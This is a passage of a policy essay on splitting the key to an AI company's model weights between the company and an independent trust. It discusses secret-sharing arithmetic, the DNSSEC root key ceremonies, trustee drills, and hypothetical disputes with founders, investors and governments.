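| Four | 94.8% | 99.6% |
| Three | 72.9% | 97.2% |

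If only three trustees are in office and all three are needed, more than a quarter of urgent requests would fail even if everybody wanted to approve them. Vacancies also reduce the number of trustees needed to block a request, from three when five are in office to two when there are four and one when there are three. A slow search for a successor could thus give one trustee a veto over a decision that the company expected a group to make.

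Requiring only two trustees would make the Trust easier to reach but also easier to corrupt. Suppose a foreign intelligence service had a 5% chance of obtaining any one trustee's share in a given year, again independently. Its chance of obtaining at least three of five shares would be about 0.12%, compared with about 0.73% for at least two of three, which is roughly six times as high. It would be better to keep the threshold at three and ensure that five people always have working shares, including trained alternates when seats are empty.

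The assumption of independence makes all these figures too optimistic. Trustees might be on the same flight to a meeting or lose contact in the same network failure. If there were a 2% chance that none of them could be reached for some shared reason, the figure for five trustees would fall from 99.1% to about 97.2%.

Even experts can lose keys. In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to annul its own online election. Three trustees each held part of the key, and all three parts were needed to decrypt the votes. Schneier explains in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one trustee, the cryptographer Moti Yung, lost his part, so nobody could recover the result. The association reran the election and required only two of the three parts. If nobody could open the backup holding the only surviving copy of a model, Anthropic would have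 to train it again, which would cost far more than rerunning an election.

### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

The best practical precedent is the signing key for the root of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Signatures that trace back to this key let computers detect forged answers. IANA, the organisation that manages the root, has used the key since 2010 in formal ceremonies attended by outside volunteers called trusted community representatives.

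IANA holds about four ceremonies a year at two secure sites, in California and Virginia. Each site has seven volunteers, and at least three must take part to make the signing device work. Another seven hold shares of a separate key that protects the backups, and five of them would have to meet to restore the signing key if the devices failed. Everyone present checks each step, and IANA streams the event live. After a few hours, the participants seal everything up and return it to the safes (Schneier, 2020, *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe*).

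In February 2020, staff were upgrading the locks on a safe the day before a ceremony when one of the mechanisms would not retract. Volunteers had already begun to arrive, and the repair would take longer than the reserve day allowed. The Register (2020) reports that a locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock. Davies (2020), the head of IANA, announced on 15 February that the safe was open, and the ceremony began about three days late.

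The delay did no harm because the ceremony was to produce signatures for April to June, so IANA had weeks to spare. It also had a complete duplicate site in Virginia. In ten years of ceremonies, IANA had fixed every earlier problem on the same day (IANA, 2020). A Trust that had promised to answer an emergency request within four hours could not have met that deadline after the same failure unless it had a second safe elsewhere.

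The pandemic caused a harder problem two months later, because the volunteers could not travel. Domain Incite (2020) reports that without another ceremony, the signatures would have stopped working in July. IANA had considered using three volunteers' credentials in their absence, either by having the volunteers send in the keys to their safe-deposit boxes or by having staff drill the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that accessing the credentials without the volunteers present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020), four volunteers ultimately sent their keys and staff stood in for them. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so that IANA would not need another one soon.

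This was a reasonable response to an emergency, and the volunteers who sent their keys had agreed to it. But it shows that the volunteers' control depended partly on IANA's restraint, because the boxes were in IANA's building and IANA could have drilled them open. The Trust should not store its devices on Anthropic's premises, even in a safe whose combination only the trustees know.

IANA's practice is a good model for safes, scripts and backups, but it is also a poor guide to how trustees would behave when they disagreed with the company. IANA's volunteers check that staff follow a published script, and are not expected to decide whether signatures should be issued that quarter. Trustees would have to judge whether a request was wise, often in private and with confidential information.

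### Replacing shares when a trustee leaves

A departing trustee may hand back a device and still keep a copy of the share. The remaining trustees can make that copy useless by changing every share without changing the key. In the small example, they add a random line that is zero at x = 0, such as 5x. The original line, 7 + 3x, becomes 7 + 8x, and the shares change from 10, 2 and 5 to 4, 1 and 9.

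Holders 1 and 2 can still recover the key, since 2 × 4 − 1 = 7. Someone who combined holder 1's old share with holder 2's new one would get 2 × 10 − 1 = 19, which is 8 modulo 11, the wrong key. A new trustee's share can be the line's height at x = 4, which is 39, or 6 modulo 11. Software can let the existing holders calculate that number together without revealing their shares to one another.

Old shares still work with other old shares, so the trustees have to destroy their old ones. If three shares are needed, a former trustee who kept one old share and found two more that others had forgotten to delete could combine them with the company's part to open the weights. Devices that overwrite old shares automatically and never let anyone export them are safer than relying on five trustees to remember to delete them.

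The Trust also needs enough working shares to make new ones. If only three trustees have shares and one dies before a successor receives a share, the other two cannot replace the missing share, and the Trust's part of the key is lost. The Trust should therefore give recovery shares to people who have no other role, as IANA does. These people could follow the same five-of-seven rule, and none of them should work for Anthropic.

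### Staff, devices and drills

Most trustees have demanding jobs elsewhere, so other people would have to do much of the daily work. A workable arrangement would probably include the following.

- Staff. The Trust needs a full-time custody officer to receive requests and keep records, and at least one security engineer who doesn't depend on Anthropic for work. Somebody also has to answer the phone at night. A week has 168 hours, so one post staffed around the clock takes at least five people once holidays and illness are included. A specialist firm could provide this more cheaply.
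- Devices. Each trustee should have two tamper-resistant devices, kept in different buildings. The device needs its own screen to show which copy of the weights it would unlock and for which machine. A trustee who reads the request on a company laptop sees only what the company's software displays.
- Checking requests. The custody officer should call back a known number before passing on a request, because a convincing imitation of the chief executive's voice is easy to produce. The engineer then checks the receiving machine's signed proof against a list that the Trust keeps itself.
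- Records. Every request, answer and use of a share should go into a log that neither Anthropic nor an individual trustee can alter.

Drills would show whether these arrangements work. The custody officer could call each trustee without warning once a month, at different hours, and record how long they took to respond. Within a year or two, the Trust could replace the 90% assumed above with a measured figure. Every quarter, the trustees could unlock a dummy file from start to finish, sometimes with one of them deliberately absent. Once a year, the recovery group should restore a test key from its backup shares.

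Some of the dummy requests should be ones the trustees ought to refuse. For example, the receiving machine's identity might not match the paperwork, or a manager might insist that there is no time for the usual callback.

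## Testing the arrangement against four disputes

Drills test whether the trustees can answer a request, but not what happens when founders, investors or a government refuse to accept the answer. The four disputes below, their timings and the custody contract behind them are invented. Anthropic's existing rules, US law and the company's 2026 disputes with federal agencies are real.

### The hypothetical design

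Suppose Anthropic has split the key into two required parts. The company holds one and the Trust holds the other, which any three of the five trustees can use. The custody contract has the clauses proposed earlier, including a list of approved sites, deadlines of 72 hours for planned requests and four hours for emergencies, listed grounds for refusal, and an agreed reviewer. Adding a site to the list, or raising the limit on data leaving the machines that serve customers, also requires a signature made with the Trust's part.

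### Founders want a copy at an unlisted site

Several founders ask to put an unreleased model at a small research site that is not on the list. They want to use it to speed up Anthropic's own research, with few people aware of the project and less logging than usual. The motive is plausible because Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as saying that AI that improves AI is the core of the company's business plan, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

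The founders act first, and the custody contract governs the request:

1. Within an hour, the Trust's custody officer confirms by phone that the request is real.
2. Within a day, the Trust's engineer checks the receiving machines and finds that they are not at an approved site.
3. By the end of the third day, the trustees vote. Three of the five decline, which is enough to block the request, and they give the insecure destination as their reason.
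4. Over the following week, the founders can take the refusal to the reviewer. If the reviewer finds that it falls outside the listed grounds, the alternates decide.

The trustees could still agree later, since a site that few people know about may be safer from spies, and normal logging and an inspection might be enough to make it acceptable. If the founders object to the logging itself, the trustees have a much stronger reason to refuse.

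Founders who expected a refusal might not ask. Somebody could copy the weights from a machine that serves customers onto a portable drive. Two terabytes fits on a drive the size of a wallet, and a limit on network traffic wouldn't stop a person from carrying it out. The founders could also train a new model at the unlisted site, so they wouldn't need to move a copy there. The contract can address this by covering any place where the company trains a frontier model. It would be much harder to stop them from training a model on the existing model's answers, which can reproduce some of its abilities without access to the weights.

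The early sign of failure would be computing equipment that doesn't match the list of sites. Chip delivery records are a better place to look for this than the company's total spending. A $50 million site would be less than 0.01% of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion in purchase commitments and leases, so an auditor is unlikely to notice it there.

### Investors try to end the Trust or starve it

Suppose that a refusal has cost Anthropic a very profitable sale, and several large funds want to remove the Trust. The funds would make the first move under the override vote, which the trust agreement governs. If the founders' Class F share counts towards that vote, the funds would need the founders' support to go any further.

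A vote at a listed company takes at least about three weeks, because federal rules generally require the company to file a draft of its voting materials at least ten days before sending them out, and Delaware requires at least ten days' notice of a meeting. A contested campaign would probably take two months. The funds could also sue if they have held enough stock for long enough to enforce the Trust's terms. An urgent case in the Court of Chancery might take a similar time.

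Investors who won the vote still could not unlock the weights, because the contract sends the Trust's share to another outside keyholder if the Trust ends. Their best move may be to leave the Trust in place and use the override to remove the succession clause, if the override applies to it. This would attract less attention than abolishing the Trust, and they could end the Trust later with a second vote. A separate agreement with the successor keyholder would make this plan harder.

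Withholding information from the Trust is quicker and needs no vote, though it does need the managers' help. They could answer questions late, cancel briefings, or delay their comments on a new trustee so that a seat stays empty. The contract lets the trustees refuse a request when information is missing, but each refusal gives the investors another example of trustees blocking business, which could help the trustees' opponents win the vote.

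To counter this, the trustees would need a dated record of what they asked for and when they got it. If managers used to answer in three days and now take twelve, the trustees should raise the delay as soon as they notice it, because once a campaign begins, a complaint about slow answers will look like an excuse.

### What a government did in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On the evening of Friday 12 June, it received an export control order covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Digital Applied (2026) describes the order as a letter from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security requiring an individual licence before any foreign national could have access. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched off both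 models for every customer within hours.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter didn't specify the security concern. The company believed the concern was a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It considered this problem narrow and no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, but it obeyed the directive. The administration blamed Anthropic. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) cites a senior official who said the company's response to the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust.

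Company executives handled the negotiations. Fortune (2026) reports that Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. On 26 June the department let a limited number of customers use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear which technical or policy changes the company had made. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement. It is not publicly known whether the trustees had any part in these talks.

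A key share would have made no difference to the shutdown, because the company can turn a model off without unlocking anything. The share would matter if the company wanted to move or restore a copy while the order was in force. US export rules treat decryption keys as "access information", and giving someone that information can require a licence if it would release controlled software to them. Trustees who helped unlock a copy for a site with foreign engineers could therefore break the law themselves.

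A trustee's nationality could matter too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model, and warns about "deemed exports", which occur when a foreign national inside the country gains access. A foreign trustee may still be able to hold a share lawfully, because a single share reveals nothing about the weights, but might have to stop reading technical briefings the evening an order was issued. If two of the five trustees were foreign nationals, the Trust would be left with exactly the three it needed. Choosing foreign trustees to put shares beyond the reach of US courts would therefore be risky and look like evasion.

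### When a government demands the weights

An order to unlock the weights is harder for the trustees than an order to keep them locked, because they may have to choose between breaking the custody contract and breaking the law. The table sets out three federal powers. No court is publicly known to have ruled on a split key, so how these powers would apply to one is a matter of legal reasoning.

| Power | What it could demand of Anthropic | What it could demand of a trustee |
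|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Documents and testimony, including where copies of the weights are | Records and testimony, and possibly the device that stores the share |
| Defense Production Act | Information, and priority for government orders over other customers | Information; a duty to use the share is much less certain |
| Export controls | A licence before certain people or places receive access | A licence before helping to unlock a copy for them |

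A subpoena normally requires people to produce what they have or say what they know. To make trustees use their shares to decrypt a file, the government would probably need a specific court order. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's phone. Apple objected, and about six weeks later the FBI withdrew because it had found another way in, so no higher court decided the matter. Trustees could ask a court to cancel or narrow a subpoena, but they probably could not rely on the right against self-incrimination, which generally doesn't protect records that a person holds for an organisation.

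The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of others when national defence requires it. Congress has to renew most of its powers periodically, so the trustees' lawyers would first check that they were in force. The rules for priority orders have allowed a supplier to reject an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic sells the use of its models, not copies of the weights, so it would have an argument for refusing. The government could reply that handing over the weights is just another way of supplying the same model. Deliberately disobeying a valid order is a crime. The Act also protects companies from damages for complying, so the Trust could not count on being able to sue Anthropic for obeying.

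The hypothetical dispute begins when an agency orders Anthropic to put a readable copy of the model weights on government machines. A valid order overrides the custody contract, but this one may not be valid. The company should tell the custody officer about the order within an hour, unless it is secret. The trustees' lawyers could ask for a hearing within days, and an appeal could take months. A sensible mandate would require trustees to obey a court order once their challenge had failed or they had chosen not to bring one. Trustees who defied a final order could be fined or jailed.

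The government has several ways around the Trust. It could demand a copy of the weights taken from the machines that serve customers, or get one from a cloud company that runs the model. It could forbid Anthropic to tell the trustees about an order, so the Trust should have a lawyer with a security clearance. Managers might also offer access in a settlement. The early sign that the Trust was being bypassed would be talks about a model's weights that had gone on for more than a day without anyone telling the Trust.

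Officials could also pressure individual trustees. A trustee who advises the government on defence may need a security clearance for that work, and could lose it after a refusal that officials dislike. No source suggests that this has happened to a trustee of Anthropic's Trust.

### The Pentagon dispute and the price of refusing

A government can also punish a refusal without demanding the weights. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026, after talks failed, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

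The department had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of them. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but may not punish Anthropic by ordering agencies to cut ties with it or barring Pentagon contractors from unrelated business with it. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

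The second ruling matters more for a keyholder. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing national security work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

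The Pentagon could make a similar argument about trustees who can withhold a new version of a model that the military depends on. The argument would be weaker than the one about Anthropic, because trustees with a key share cannot change how a model behaves or switch off a copy they have already unlocked. The custody contract should state these limits. Even so, the trustees should expect that a refusal affecting the military could lose the company far more than one contract, and that courts might not reverse the damage.

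### A break-in with two seats vacant

In the last dispute, intruders get into a data centre at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. Two trustee seats are vacant, so all three remaining trustees have to answer, and under the earlier assumptions the chance of reaching them all is only about 73%.

Anthropic's security staff act first, under the emergency clause of the custody contract. Within minutes they can disconnect the site and shut down its machines, neither of which needs a key. They can also send an encrypted backup to a refuge site that the trustees approved in advance, since moving the backup does not decrypt it. The company needs the Trust only when it wants to decrypt the backup and restart the service. The custody officer starts calling trustees within the first hour, and the request goes to the alternates at the end of the fourth hour.

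If the contract named no alternates, one trustee on a long flight could keep the model offline all day. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, a complete 12-hour outage would put roughly $90 million of sales at risk. Subscribers might not all ask for refunds, but some would leave.

An emergency share that works without the trustees is the obvious remedy, but it could also let a manager avoid them. A professional custodian could keep the share in a sealed device and release it if the company declared an emergency and the Trust did not answer. To exploit this, a manager would need only a believable emergency and a time when the trustees were hard to reach, and could create the emergency by shutting down a working site.

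Several limits would make this abuse harder. The emergency share could work only for machines already on the approved list. Releasing it could alert every trustee, director and alternate at once, and an outside reviewer could examine each use within a week. Afterwards, the company and the Trust would replace the affected keys. But the alert would be of little use if the weights left before anyone responded.

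The early signs of failure would appear months before the break-in. They include a seat left vacant for more than 60 days, a trustee who misses two drills in a row, and managers who label more and more ordinary requests as emergencies.

### Open or shut when nobody answers

A custody contract has to specify whether a request that nobody answers is approved or refused. Some electric door locks release when the power fails so that people can escape a fire, while a bank vault stays shut because the owner would rather wait for a locksmith than lose what is inside.

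Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose that a delay costs $100 million and a stolen copy does $10 billion of harm. Opening by default is then better only if the share of unanswered requests that are dishonest is below:

$100 million ÷ ($100 million + $10 billion) ≈ 1%

That share may be much higher than it looks, because a dishonest manager can make a request when the trustees cannot answer. The more reliably the trustees answer honest requests, the larger the share of unanswered requests that are dishonest. Suppose that only 1% of all emergency requests are dishonest, but that all of these are made when the trustees cannot answer. With three trustees in office, honest requests go unanswered about 27% of the time, and about 3.6% of the unanswered requests are dishonest. With five trustees, honest requests almost always get an answer, so more than half of the unanswered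 ones are dishonest.

Both calculations favour keeping the weights locked when a mistake would let a full copy of them get out. Other acts carry less risk, and the contract could set different rules for them.

| Act | If the Trust does not answer | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a site or shutting down machines | The company acts alone | Managers can cause an outage |
| Moving an encrypted copy to a refuge site approved in advance | The company acts alone and tells the Trust within an hour | There is another locked copy to guard |
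| Restarting service on approved machines | The alternates decide; after 12 hours, the emergency share opens the weights | A manager who can keep everyone silent for 12 hours gets readable weights on those machines |
| Making a full copy readable anywhere else | The weights stay shut | An honest request may wait for days |

The third rule is the most debatable. A company with spare readable copies at several sites could lose one without stopping its service, so it would not need the emergency share, but a company with a single backup probably would need it.

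### A yearly checklist

An outside assessor could complete the following checks once a year. If the company or the Trust will not answer, the assessor should record a failure.

- Copies. Choose one frontier model at random and account for every readable copy, including those on cloud suppliers' machines.
- Ways round the key. Have an outside team try to obtain a readable copy without the Trust's share, using the permissions that a senior manager normally has.
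- Sites. Compare delivery records for chips with the approved list.
- Votes. Work out who could end the Trust or change the custody contract under the documents now in force.
- Information. Measure how long managers took to answer the trustees' questions, and list what they withheld.
- People. Count the days on which fewer than five people had working shares, and read the results of the night drills.
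- Government orders. Ask the company and the Trust separately which orders they may disclose, and investigate any difference.
- Emergencies. Examine every use of the emergency share, and every request that managers labelled urgent.
- Decisions. Read a sample of approvals as well as refusals, and ask whether the trustees had enough information to decide.
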